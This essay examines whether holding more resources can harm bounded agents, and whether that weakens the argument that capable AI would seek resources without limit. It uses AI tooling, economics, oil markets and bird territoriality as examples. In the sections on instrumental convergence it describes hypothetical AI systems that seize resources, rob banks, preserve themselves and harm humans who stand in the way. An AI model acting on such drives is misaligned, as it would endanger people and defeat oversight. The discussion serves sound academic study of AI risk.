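# When More Resources Leave a Bounded Agent Worse Off, and Whether Such Costs Would Limit Capable AI

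## What it would mean for resources to hurt an agent

An agent is anything that has goals and acts to achieve them, such as a person, a company, a government or a computer program. Agents usually do better with more money, staff or computing power. In the standard theory of rational choice, having more can never leave them worse off, because they can leave any surplus unused. Real agents can't always do that, because they have to store what they own, look after it and decide what to do with it, and sometimes others want to take it. How much this matters has become a question in AI safety, where a long-standing argument holds that almost any capable AI system would try to gather resources without end.

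GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, uses a language model that works on a programmer's files by calling tools, which are separate programs that do things such as analyse a codebase. In the code editor VS Code, the assistant came with 40 built-in tools. GitHub cut the default set to 13, and the assistant's success rate on software benchmarks rose. EngGist's *How we're making GitHub Copilot smarter with fewer tools*, a summary of the company's announcement, reports a gain of 2 to 5 percentage points and responses that were 400 milliseconds faster on average. Some of the gain may well have come from two new systems that GitHub introduced at the same time, for grouping tools and picking out the relevant ones. Still, nothing had forced the model to use the other 27 tools. If it had ignored them whenever they were no help, removing them could not have raised its score. GitHub's explanation is that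 a model runs into its limits when it reasons across too many tools at once.

### Agents, resources and power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes artificial agents, very roughly, as AI systems that have goals in the outside world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. The same description works for agents in general if it is extended to people and firms.

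A bounded agent is one whose time, memory, computation or knowledge is too limited for it always to find its best action. Every real agent is bounded in this sense, a condition the economist Herbert Simon called bounded rationality. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies Simon's idea to AI agents, which have limited information, computation and time, and so settle on a course of action that looks adequate instead of computing the best plan over all possible futures, as an ideal agent would. For example, the model inside Copilot has to choose which tool to call from a list, and it sometimes chooses the wrong one.

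A resource is anything that widens what an agent can do, such as money, energy, computing power, staff, territory or information. Power is the range of outcomes an agent can bring about. Because actions have uncertain results, Tarsney defines this range as the set of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent could produce through its choice of strategy. In the simplest version, one position gives more power than another if it offers every distribution the other offers and at least one more. An all-purpose resource such as money or computing power might also raise the agent's chance of success at whatever it tries.

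An agent can have fewer resources without having less power. Vercel, a software company, reports that its internal data-analysis agent became more accurate after engineers removed 80% of its tools. But the engineers also let the agent query the company's data warehouse directly, where before it had needed a separate tool for each business measure. The agent had fewer tools but could probably answer a wider range of questions, so it's doubtful that it had less power. This makes the case weaker evidence for the benefits of having fewer resources than it first appears.

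It is usually safer to ask whether more of a specific resource helps an agent than whether more power does. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power can reliably predict which of two positions an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. An agent that would be happy with most outcomes wants the power to avoid the few terrible ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants the power to reach the few good ones. Some positions offer more of the first kind of power but less of the second.

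The last term is carrying cost: what an agent loses by holding a resource, as distinct from the price of acquiring it. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives a simple model of an agent that works through a series of tasks and can equip itself with a component that makes each one easier. The component saves Δ units of work at every stage, costs an initial amount C once, and costs a further κ at every stage for as long as the agent keeps it. Over H stages the agent gains

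H × (Δ − κ) − C.

Suppose the component saves 5 units of work per stage, takes 2 to maintain and took 12 to acquire. The agent recovers the initial 12 units after four stages. If maintenance then rises to 6, the agent loses one unit at every stage it keeps the component, and the initial 12 units have no bearing on whether to keep it.

Keeping a resource can require things other than money. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) describes a delivery company that needs people as well as money to operate its vehicles, so its limited manpower restricts which combinations of equipment it can usefully own. Bostrom (2012) mentions a more drastic example from biology in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently. After that it has little need for complex information processing,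 and it digests part of its own brain.

### The claim that almost any agent would want more

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". One of these is the drive to acquire resources. All computation and physical action use up space, time, matter and free energy, so, he wrote, "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources." Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* uses that sentence as its central example.

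Omohundro's standard illustration is a robot built to win as many games of chess as possible. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors. Nothing in the goal of winning at chess counts against getting the computing power and money by breaking into computers or robbing banks.

Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. He argues that certain means would make an agent more likely to succeed across "a wide range of final goals" and in many situations, and that many intelligent agents, even with very different goals, are therefore likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, improving one's thinking, improving technology, and acquiring resources.

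Bostrom argues that even an agent with modest goals would have reason to want a great many resources, because with mature technology basic resources can serve nearly any purpose and become steadily easier to acquire. An agent that cared only about its home planet could use matter from elsewhere to build defences around the planet, or computers that work out better ways of running it. An agent whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check the count again and again, so long as doing so had no relevant downside and the agent had no better use for those resources.

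An AI that seeks resources could endanger people because they need matter and energy too. Bostrom concludes that an AI whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to remove whatever threatened it. Human beings are both a resource and a possible threat, so such an AI could have reason to harm them without any malice. Tarsney notes that the argument for catastrophe needs two more premises: that developers can't be confident of having trained this tendency out of a system before they deploy it, and that a system with superhuman abilities and this tendency would be catastrophically dangerous.

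Critics have disputed the first step. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that Bostrom's thesis conflates a claim about what would help agents with a claim about what agents will pursue. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, he writes, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A tendency to seek some power also doesn't show that an agent would seek enough to disempower humanity permanently, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments don't establish this stronger claim.

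That objection depends on the other things an agent values. Carrying costs raise a separate doubt, which would apply even to an agent that valued only paperclips. Arbital says an agent would use every joule of energy it could get if, for each plan open to it, there were a better plan that used one joule more. This condition fails if the cost of holding and managing resources grows fast enough, because past some amount the plan with the extra joule is worse. Bostrom allows for something like this when he says that agents without the technology to acquire resources cheaply may not find it worth investing in more, and that an agent might prefer less knowledge if knowledge took too much storage or processing. But his case for unlimited acquisition rests mainly on the falling cost of getting resources, which differs from the cost of having them.

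Some definitions would also settle the question in advance. Tarsney quotes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who observes that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without incurring costs, then power is trivially valuable to everyone. Leaving costs out of the definition keeps open the question of whether more power can leave an agent worse off.

### A cost, a stopping point and a net harm

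Someone who complains that more is worse may mean one of three things, and people slide between them easily.

In the mildest sense, a resource hurts an agent if it costs something to hold, even when the benefit is greater than the cost. Suppose a courier has one van that brings in $100 a day and costs $30 a day to park, insure and maintain, leaving $70. A second van brings in another $80 a day and costs another $30. With both vans, the courier spends twice as much on upkeep but is $50 a day better off.

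A stronger claim is that there is a stopping point, an amount beyond which one more unit leaves the agent worse off. Suppose a third van would bring in another $50 a day and a fourth only $20, since few parcels are left to carry. Upkeep is $30 a day per van, so the courier clears $140 a day with three vans and would clear $130 with four, which makes three the stopping point. A courier who knows this buys three and loses nothing by having the option to buy a fourth.

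Receiving a fourth van as a present would also do the courier no harm if the courier could give it away again. Economists call this free disposal: the ability to refuse, ignore or discard a resource without penalty. *A Prince, a Pauper, Power, Panama* illustrates it with a prince, who can put on rags without anyone's permission, and a pauper, who can live as a prince only if the prince allows it. The theorem that resources can't hurt rests mostly on free disposal. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the theorem holds only if the old options stay available on terms no worse than before.

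Net harm is the case in which an agent with more of a resource ends up worse off, by its own goals, than the same agent with less. If a lease ties the courier to the fourth van for a year, the courier is $10 a day worse off until the lease ends. Net harm can also occur without upkeep. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a software agent with 13 tools completes 70 tasks out of 100. Adding 27 tools makes 4 more tasks possible, but the longer list leads the agent to choose the wrong tool on 9 tasks it would otherwise have completed, so it now completes 65. The extra tools were free and the agent could have ignored them all, but it lost 5 tasks because it couldn't reliably tell when to ignore them.

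The three claims have very different implications for the argument about AI. If holding resources merely has drawbacks, an AI system would still do better with more, and the argument stands. A stopping point would limit what a well-informed system had reason to acquire, but that limit might be too high to protect people, since a system that stopped at one solar system would still have taken the Earth. Net harm is the most striking claim and the hardest to draw conclusions from. An agent that foresees the harm will turn the resource down if it can, but one that doesn't may pursue the resource and harm itself. Evidence that resources hurt bounded agents therefore isn't yet evidence that such agents would leave resources alone.

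### Worse off by whose standard, and compared with what

Resources hurt an agent when having them leaves it worse off by the standard of its own goals. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, counts a system as exploited when it loses resources with no compensating benefit "according to its own values", and the same test works for harm of any kind. The test counts only losses to the agent that holds the resource. Bostrom gives the example of the mechanized loom, which made textile production more efficient and threatened to make handloom weavers' skills obsolete. The weavers may have had good reason to oppose the loom, but it did not hurt the mill owner who held it. Similarly, an AI system that seized a power grid to prove theorems would do terrible damage, but if it proved more theorems as a result, the grid helped it by this standard.

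To tell whether resources hurt an agent, we compare it with the same agent holding less. A slow company of 50,000 people and a quick one of 50 also differ in age, in what they sell and in who chose to work there, so comparing them doesn't show that size causes the slowness. We would need to know how the large company would do with fewer people and everything else unchanged. Nobody can observe that directly, and much of the difficulty in this subject comes from finding reasonable substitutes. Copilot comes fairly close, with the same models and benchmarks before and after, but its new tool-sorting systems could also have affected the results.

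Paying too much for a resource is different from being harmed by having it. A courier who overpaid for a van made a bad purchase, but the van may still bring in more than it costs to run. Net harm also doesn't prove that the agent was foolish. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* suggests judging a bounded agent's decision by the information, time and resources it had when it decided. By that test, an agent can decide sensibly at every step and still end up worse off than it would have been with fewer resources.

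The proof that extra resources can't hurt an ideal agent relies on assumptions, including free disposal. We can judge a particular case by checking whether the agent meets each one. If it fails one, harm is possible, but only evidence can settle whether harm occurs and how large it is. We also need to ask whether more capable agents would suffer less, since harm that is severe for a committee or a present-day language model may be minor for a better planner.

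## Why more options cannot hurt an ideal agent, and what the proof assumes

Suppose an ideal agent can choose between two options, one worth 10 to it and the other worth 6. It takes the one worth 10. If it also gets an option worth 8, it still takes the one worth 10. If it then gets an option worth 12, it takes that instead and gains 2. Adding options can never leave it with less than 10, because it can still choose the option worth 10.

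The general proof is one line long. Let A be the set of options the agent has now, and let B be a larger set that contains all of A. The best option in A is also in B, so

max(B) ≥ max(A).

An option can be a whole plan with uncertain results. Its worth is then its expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value to the agent multiplied by that outcome's probability. Sienicki and Sienicki state the result for plans of this kind, holding the environment and the agent's goal fixed. They point out that the larger set need not be strictly better (the option worth 8 added nothing), and that the result doesn't establish whether a trained AI system would use its extra options well.

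More resources widen what an agent can do. Someone who receives $100 can put it in a drawer and do everything they could do before, or spend it and do something new. The $100 can't hurt them if keeping it in a drawer is harmless.

### Free information

The best-known version of the proof concerns information, which is also a resource. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal agent never does worse, on average, by making a free observation before it chooses. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retraces Good's proof and identifies a forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician. Good was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. If a probability is just a relation between a statement and some evidence, then one based on little evidence is as correct as one based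 on a lot. Good answered that people who act on more evidence can expect to do at least as well as those who act on less.

One of Hosiasson's examples is a photographer who must decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday, when it will be possible to take pictures only in fine weather. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the trip is worth 10 if the weather is fine and −6 if it rains, that staying at home is worth 0, and that the chance of rain is one half. Going is worth 2 on average, so the photographer goes. A perfectly reliable forecast would raise the number of possible plans from two to four:

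| Plan | Average worth |
|---|---|
| Go whatever the forecast | 2 |
| Stay at home whatever the forecast | 0 |
| Go only if the forecast is fine | 5 |
| Go only if the forecast is rain | −3 |

The first two plans were available without the forecast. The forecast added two more, one of them better than either of the first two. If the forecast had been no better than a coin toss, neither new plan would have beaten 2, and the photographer would have ignored the forecast and gone.

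Good's algebra gives the same result. An agent that observes first can pick the best act for each possible finding, so its expected result is a sum of maxima. This is never smaller than the maximum of a sum, which is the expected result if the agent doesn't observe and must pick one act to cover all the findings. As Tarsney explains, an agent that accepts free information can still act as it would have acted without it, so it can get anything it could have got by declining.

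Good assumed that the cost of observing is negligible. If getting the forecast used up time worth 4 to the photographer, the best plan that used it would bring only 1, less than going without looking. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the usual defence of the principle, which is that every apparent exception involves a hidden cost of learning. That defence is probably sound, but it makes the principle less useful to a real agent, which has to find out what its costs are.

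### Why resources are "never detrimental" in one model

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) set out to turn Omohundro's claim about resource acquisition into a theorem. They imagine a universe divided into regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions, holding back as many as it likes, and takes an action in each region. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. Actions change the region's state and may use up or produce resources. At the end the agent scores each region's final state and adds up the scores. Because the agent is ideal, it follows a strategy that achieves the highest possible total.

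The agent may be indifferent to a region, meaning it gives the region the same score whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask whether it would leave such a region alone. Their answer depends on what they call a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that gives back all the resources the agent puts in and at some point gives back more. They have in mind things like solar panels, which take energy to build but later return it.

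Theorem 2 in the paper covers an agent that is indifferent to a region but could use a cheap lunch there to achieve something better elsewhere. Suppose the agent can score at most 10 in the rest of the universe without the region's resources, and could score 12 with them. The region itself contributes the same amount to the score either way, so every optimal strategy takes resources from it. Another theorem extends this to an agent that cares about the region a little. If the region's state can change the agent's score by at most 1, a gain of 2 elsewhere still outweighs it.

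In the paper's toy example, each region is a string of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in every region except one, which it doesn't care about. It can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy and use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If the other regions contain enough 0s, every optimal strategy burns all or all but one of the bits in the region the agent doesn't care about. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that we already knew that an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly.

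The model also contains a strong assumption about unused resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that resources can only give an agent more freedom of action, and so "they are never detrimental". In their model this is true because of the rule for what the agent has at the next step:

next step's resources = resources not allocated + resources that come back from the regions.

Resources the agent holds back carry over in full to the next step. Holding them uses no other resources, requires no guarding, and doesn't affect the state of any region. The proof of Theorem 2 also relies on the agent being free to leave resources unused. If a strategy spends resources in a region and gets nothing extra back, the agent could have left them unallocated and done equally well everywhere else.

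The conclusion could change if every idle unit used up a little energy at each step. An agent with a large reserve might then run short of energy it needed for something else, and it would be better off with a smaller reserve. Resources would still never hurt the agent if it could throw the reserve away, but that would have to be a separate assumption.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is unrealistic, since finding the strategy with the highest expected utility is intractable in any realistic environment. They write that the model "is not suited for analyzing the conditions" under which a given bounded agent would start to behave like this, and they suspect that a model of bounded agents might reveal additional reasons to want resources. A bounded agent can use more computing power to think, which an agent that already knows its best strategy doesn't need. Being bounded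 can therefore make a resource more valuable as well as more troublesome, and we can't tell in advance which effect will be larger.

### More power for an agent with unknown goals

Tarsney gets similar results without regions or rules for resources. He defines power as a range of probability distributions over outcomes, and asks which of two positions we should expect an agent to choose if we know nothing about its goals. He represents this ignorance with a "random agent", which maximizes expected utility for goals drawn from a lottery that favours no outcome over another.

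Proposition 1 in his paper covers the simplest case, which he calls inclusion, where one position offers everything the other does and more. A random agent chooses the larger position more than half the time, but not always. By the opening proof, the larger position is at least as good for every possible goal. It is better for some goals, because one of the extra possibilities serves them best. For the remaining goals, the two positions are equally good, and the agent is equally likely to choose either.

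A stricter relation, interiority, requires the larger position to extend the smaller one in every direction. For example, if there are three possible outcomes, a weak position might let the agent set the probability of each anywhere between 20% and 50%, as long as they add up to 100%, while a strong position allows anywhere between 10% and 70%. In the strong position, an agent that wants one particular outcome can give it a 70% chance instead of 50%, and an agent that only wants to avoid one outcome can cut the chance of that outcome from 20% to 10%. Proposition 2 is that a random agent is practically certain to choose the strong position, because it can improve on its best plan from the weak position by moving a little more probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

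Because the gain under interiority is strict, the agent would accept a small loss or risk to get it. Tarsney admits that treating money or computing power as an all-round improvement of this kind involves "quite a bit of idealization". Most real choices open some possibilities and close off others, so neither relation ranks them. The results may be more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

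Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, is less impressed by results of this kind, arguing that cost-free power is trivially valuable, but so are cost-free birthday candles, and nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will collect those. If power instead means having more options, costs included, the claim that it is valuable is no longer trivial, but it may be false. Gallow notes that a longer menu takes more deliberation and that having more choices than others can cause resentment and competition, so it can be rational to prefer a curated list.

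Tarsney's propositions are nontrivial, since it takes some work to show that the extra possibilities are strictly better for some goals. But Gallow is right that they don't settle whether a real resource enlarges an agent's position in the way they require. Neither proposition covers a resource that adds one possibility and removes another.

### Measuring power by perfect play

Turner's team proposed a numerical measure of power, written POWER, and their work is among the most cited in this debate. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, picture an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal value of a state, V*, is the total reward an agent would collect from there if it followed the best possible policy. Later rewards count for less, according to a discount rate γ between 0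 and 1. The measure is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)],

where the average runs over many possible reward functions, in other words over many possible goals. R(s) is the reward for being in state s already. Turner and colleagues subtract it because the agent has no control over it, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit when the agent is very patient.

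If the reward in each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2. For a very patient agent, a state from which it can settle in either of two places has a POWER of 2/3, and one with three such places has a POWER of 3/4. These are the averages of the highest of one, two and three random draws. An extra draw never lowers the highest, so extra places to settle never lower POWER.

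V* is a maximum over all policies, including ones the agent could never find. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues note that there is a policy under which the reader picks a winning lottery ticket, though it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. They then describe an agent at a fork with astronomically many possible actions. If it goes left, half of its next actions lead to one final state and half to another. If it goes right, one action leads to a third final state, one leads to a fourth, and all the others lead to a fifth.

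A perfect player can choose among three final states on the right and two on the left, so the right has more POWER. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so in practice it can reach two states on the left and one on the right. With the random rewards above, the perfect player averages 3/4 on the right. The learner averages only 1/2 there, and would average 2/3 on the left.

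To fix this, the appendix suggests replacing the best possible policy with the best policy the agent knows about. The left path then scores higher for the learner, and the agent's power rises as it learns. The rare actions on the right would harm the learner only if it, or someone advising it, chose the right-hand path because of them. The paper's main theorems use the original measure. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI agents would seek power.

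### The five assumptions

The claim that more can't hurt depends on free disposal, the assumption that an agent can ignore whatever it is given. Under this assumption, the option worth 10 is still available after the option worth 8 arrives, and the photographer can act as if there were no forecast. The assumption fails when accepting something new rules out something the agent could do before. For example, someone who inherits a dog can no longer leave for a week at an hour's notice.

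Free holding means that an agent loses nothing by keeping a resource it doesn't use. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's rule for unallocated resources is an example. Without free holding, an agent whose best option is worth 10 ends up with 7 if it loses 3 looking after things it never uses.

The proofs also assume that the agent chooses without error and without using time or other resources. A real agent might mistakenly pick the option worth 8 over the option worth 10 one time in four. Adding the option worth 8 would then lower its average result from 10 to 9.5, even though the better option remained available. Time spent comparing options can also lower the average result of an agent that never makes a mistake.

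The proof also assumes a single decision-maker with stable goals. Tarsney assumes that his agents are certain that their utilities won't change and that they will keep maximizing expected utility. People often lack that certainty. A smoker who is trying to quit may rank a cigarette last in the morning and first at midnight, and is better off without a packet in the house. A company can have the same problem even if nobody changes their mind, because the managers who control a new budget may want different things from the owners.

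Finally, the proofs assume that others do not respond to the options an agent has, so the value of each option does not depend on what else the agent could do. Suppose a buyer with $12,000 offers $10,000 for a used car. A buyer with only $10,000 could make the same offer, but a seller who knows about the first buyer's extra money may hold out for more. This cannot happen in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, because no region reacts to the resources an agent keeps in reserve.

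### Why the agent does not simply put the resource down

Free disposal is the most important of the five assumptions, because with it the result can still hold when one of the others fails. Let V(S) be what an agent ends up with if it holds a set of resources S, after upkeep, mistakes, internal conflicts and the reactions of rivals. V(S) can fall as S grows, as it did from 10 to 9.5 for the agent that confused two options. But if the agent can first choose which resources to keep, correctly and without losing anything in the process, it will keep the subset with the highest V. If it then receives something extra, it can still choose any subset it could have kept before, so the highest V available to it can't fall. This is the opening proof applied to the choice of what to keep.

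An agent that can do this has a remedy for each of the other failures. An owner can sell a machine that costs too much to maintain. Someone who knows that long menus confuse them can throw away the new menu unread and order from the old one. The smoker can destroy the cigarettes in the morning, and the car buyer can put the extra $2,000 somewhere out of reach.

But the remedies also have conditions. The smoker has to act before midnight. The seller has to believe the $2,000 is out of reach, since getting rid of the money secretly would not change the price. And an agent has to know what to discard, which may take as much thought as the choice it was trying to avoid. An agent with a short list that already works can easily ignore additions to it, but one that receives 40 options at once has no such list to go back to.

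If an agent can dispose of a resource for a fee, the fee limits the loss it has to accept. The courier with a fourth van loses $10 a day on a one-year lease, or $3,650 in total. If the courier could cancel on the first day for $500, the loss need not exceed $500. A courier who didn't notice the problem until the end of the year would still lose the full $3,650.

So when someone claims that a resource leaves its owner worse off, we should ask why the owner doesn't set it aside. A contract or law may prevent it, or the owner may not know what is causing the harm. The person who decides whether to keep the resource may benefit from it while it harms others. In some cases the resource is worth having, and the complaint is only about its upkeep. With Copilot, the reason is probably that a language model has to read its list of tools before it can ignore any of them. By then the long list may already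 have harmed the model's performance, and GitHub's engineers, rather than the model, shortened it.

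## The cost of storing, maintaining and defending what is held

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, holding resources is free, because whatever an agent leaves idle stays unchanged until the agent wants it. Most real goods are harder to keep. Vans rust, warehouse space has to be rented, and the owner of anything valuable may have to keep other people away from it. When holding isn't free, an agent has to weigh what a resource brings in against what it takes to store, maintain and defend it.

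### Where to stop

Let B(R) be the total benefit an agent gets from holding an amount R of a resource, and C(R) the total cost of holding it. The agent does best where B(R) − C(R) is largest. If extra units bring in less and less compared with what they cost to keep, that is the point where the last unit only just pays for itself:

B′(R) = C′(R).

B′ is the marginal benefit, the amount by which the total benefit rises with one more unit, and C′ is the marginal cost.

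The courier's vans each cost $30 a day to keep, and the first four brought in $100, $80, $50 and $20. Suppose four vans can carry every parcel, so any extra van brings in nothing.

| Vans | Income per day | Upkeep per day | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $30 | $70 |
| 3 | $230 | $90 | $140 |
| 4 | $250 | $120 | $130 |
| 6 | $250 | $180 | $70 |
| 8 | $250 | $240 | $10 |
| 9 | $250 | $270 | −$20 |

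The stopping point is three vans, since a courier with four or more is worse off than with three. With eight, the courier still makes a little money, but at nine total cost exceeds total benefit, and the courier is worse off than with no vans at all. In both cases the harm lasts only while the courier can't get rid of the surplus vans.

Upkeep doesn't always limit how much an agent wants to hold. If every van brought in $100 a day and cost $30 a day to keep, however many the courier had, the courier would want as many as possible. Similarly, an AI system that had to spend a tenth of its energy guarding the rest would still gain from every extra joule if it always had a good use for energy. Holding costs limit what an agent wants only if the marginal cost catches up with the marginal benefit, either because upkeep grows faster than the holding or because the agent runs out of good uses.

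### How much stock to keep

*How Many Parts to Make at Once* (Harris, 1913) gives a formula for how large a batch a factory should produce when each batch costs money to set up and unsold parts cost money to store. The same reasoning works for a shop that orders goods from a supplier.

Suppose the shop sells D items a year at a steady rate, pays K for each order whatever its size, and pays h to hold one item for a year. If it orders Q items at a time, it places D/Q orders a year. Its stock falls steadily from Q to zero between deliveries, so it holds Q/2 items on average. The yearly cost is

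DK/Q + hQ/2.

A larger order reduces the first term and increases the second. At the best size, the saving from ordering one more item at a time, DK/Q², equals the extra holding cost, h/2. Solving for Q gives

Q* = √(2DK/h).

With yearly sales of 1,200 items, a cost of $50 per order and a yearly holding cost of $3 per item, the best order size is √(2 × 1,200 × 50 ÷ 3), or 200 items.

| Items per order | Ordering cost | Holding cost | Total per year |
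|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1,200 | $75 | $1,275 |
| 100 | $600 | $150 | $750 |
| 200 | $300 | $300 | $600 |
| 400 | $150 | $600 | $750 |
| 800 | $75 | $1,200 | $1,275 |

Ordering 800 items at a time costs more than twice as much as ordering 200, the best order size, and so does ordering 50. Ordering half or twice the best amount adds only 25%. A shop that orders 800 may still do well. If it makes $3 on each item before these costs, it earns $2,325 a year, compared with $3,000 at the best order size. It will also sell all 800 items in eight months, and its next order can be smaller.

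The best order quantity balances holding costs, which favor smaller orders, against set-up costs, which favor larger ones, so it changes when either cost does. The abstract of Harris's article wrongly treats the two costs as separate limits, with interest on money tied up in stock setting a maximum quantity worth making and set-up costs setting a minimum. Erlenkotter (2013), in *Ford Whitman Harris's Economical Lot Size Model*, suspects that an editor wrote this without understanding the problem. If the shop's holding cost fell from $3 to 75 cents, its best order would double to 400. An agent that gets better at storing things may therefore hold more of them.

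### Oil with nowhere to go

Unlike a shop, whose customers take its stock away, some oil traders had no customers to take oil from them on 20 April 2020, when the price of a major US oil contract fell below zero for the first time since trading in it began in 1983.

The futures contract was an agreement to buy or sell West Texas Intermediate crude oil at a price set in advance, for delivery in May. Each contract covers 1,000 barrels, and anyone who still holds one as a buyer when it expires has to take the oil at Cushing, Oklahoma, unless they have arranged something else. According to EIA's *Low liquidity and limited available storage pushed WTI crude oil futures prices* (2020), an analysis by the US government's energy statistics agency, only about 1% of contracts normally end in delivery, because most traders never intend to take the oil and sell before then.

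The pandemic had cut demand for fuel, and producers had not yet cut output to match. Tanks at Cushing were 76% full, and other companies may already have leased much of the remaining space. According to CFTC's *Trading in NYMEX WTI Crude Oil Futures Contract* (2020), a report by staff at the US futures regulator, the May contract opened at $17.73 a barrel, fell as low as −$40.32 and settled at −$37.63. A trader who sold one contract at the settlement price paid someone $37,630 to take over a claim to 1,000 barrels of oil.

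Both conditions for net harm held here. The oil would have cost these traders more than it was worth to them, and they had to pay to get rid of it. They would have been better off never buying the contract.

The oil was a burden only to someone who had nowhere to store it. The contract for June delivery settled at about $20.43, which was $58.06 higher than the one for May. In principle, a company with storage could have collected $37.63 a barrel for accepting oil in May and agreed to sell it a month later at the June price.

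It's hard to say how much of the fall was due to storage. All the other delivery months settled above zero that day, and the May contract was back at $10.01 the next day. The EIA also blames a shortage of traders willing to take over the contracts, and concludes that negative prices were mainly confined to the financial market. The number of open May contracts at the start of the session was 69% above the average for that stage over the previous year, so unusually many traders still had to close their positions. In *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the CFTC Staff Report*, Berkovitz (2020) called the CFTC staff's work "incomplete and inadequate" because it did not identify a root cause.

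### When a territory is worth defending

*Good guardian, bad parent*, a study of Darwin's finches, lists the usual drawbacks of defending a territory: time spent patrolling and signalling, injuries from fights, greater exposure to predators, and less time for everything else.

In *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems* (1964), Brown proposed that birds evolve to defend a resource only when it is "economically defendable", meaning that the advantages of defending it outweigh the time, energy, lost opportunities and risk of injury. Cormorants defend their nests but not their food, because they can't keep other birds out of the sea where they feed. Sage grouse could physically defend a feeding area for their young, but they would gain nothing because food isn't scarce in the breeding season, and fighting near the nest could attract predators.

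The best-known test of the idea is Frank Gill and Larry Wolf's study of golden-winged sunbirds, a nectar-eating species, in Kenya. They compared the energy the birds used to defend a patch of flowers with the energy that defending it saved. According to *Revisiting Gill and Wolf 1975* (Sridhar, 2020), defending a territory saved more energy than it used when nectar levels were low, but not when they were high.

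*Modeling Resource Competition*, a set of lecture notes from the College of the Holy Cross, works through Gill and Wolf's numbers, which make the reason easier to see. A sunbird burns about 0.4 kilocalories an hour while sitting, 1.0 while foraging and 3.0 while chasing intruders. Gill and Wolf estimated these rates partly from research on other birds. If the average flower holds V microlitres of nectar, a sunbird needs about 7.74/V hours of foraging to get through a day.

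Suppose that defending a patch adds one microlitre of nectar to each flower, and that the owner sits during the foraging time this saves. Each hour of sitting instead of foraging saves 0.6 kilocalories, and each hour of chasing uses 2.6 kilocalories more than sitting. The table shows how much chasing would use up the energy saved.

| Nectar per flower, undefended → defended | Foraging time saved per day | Energy saved | Chasing it would pay for |
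|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 microlitres | 3.9 hours | 2.3 kcal | 54 minutes |
| 2 → 3 microlitres | 1.3 hours | 0.8 kcal | 18 minutes |
| 3 → 4 microlitres | 0.6 hours | 0.4 kcal | 9 minutes |

Judging from their energy budgets, the sunbirds chased intruders for about 14 to 18 minutes a day. Chasing for that long clearly saves more energy than it uses when undefended flowers hold one microlitre of nectar, barely does so at two, and wastes energy at three.

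Gill and Wolf checked the prediction against another season in *Nectar Loss by Golden-Winged Sunbirds to Competitors*. They marked flowers in Kenya and recorded every bird that fed from them over four-hour mornings. In 1975, a wet year with plenty of flowers, males got 2.7 microlitres per flower without defending anything. Under the earlier model, a territory would have had to yield between 4.0 and 5.5 microlitres per flower to be worth defending. A male that kept out every competitor would have got only about 4.4, and in practice owners lost about 8% of their nectar to intruders, so a territory would at best have roughly broken even. The birds mostly didn't defend the flowers, except occasionally on days when undefended ones yielded as little as 1 to 1.5 microlitres.

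Territories did protect their owners' food. Males without a territory lost 36% to 46% of the nectar they could have had and had to forage 72% longer to make up for it, while owners had to forage 17% longer. But most of the data on owners came from the dry year of 1973, so the two groups of birds weren't compared under the same conditions.

Experiments on rufous hummingbirds came closer to showing a bird finding its stopping point. These birds defend flowers at stops along a 2,000-mile migration, when they need to put on weight. Stanford University's *Optimally Foraging Hummers* describes how Lynn Carpenter, David Paton and Mark Hixon covered half the flowers in a territory with cloth, and the owner then enlarged its territory. The researchers also replaced the bird's favourite perch with one mounted on a sensitive scale, which weighed the bird every time it landed. The hummingbirds adjusted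 the size of their territories by trial and error until they were gaining as much weight per day as they could, and so ended up following the marginal rule without needing to know it.

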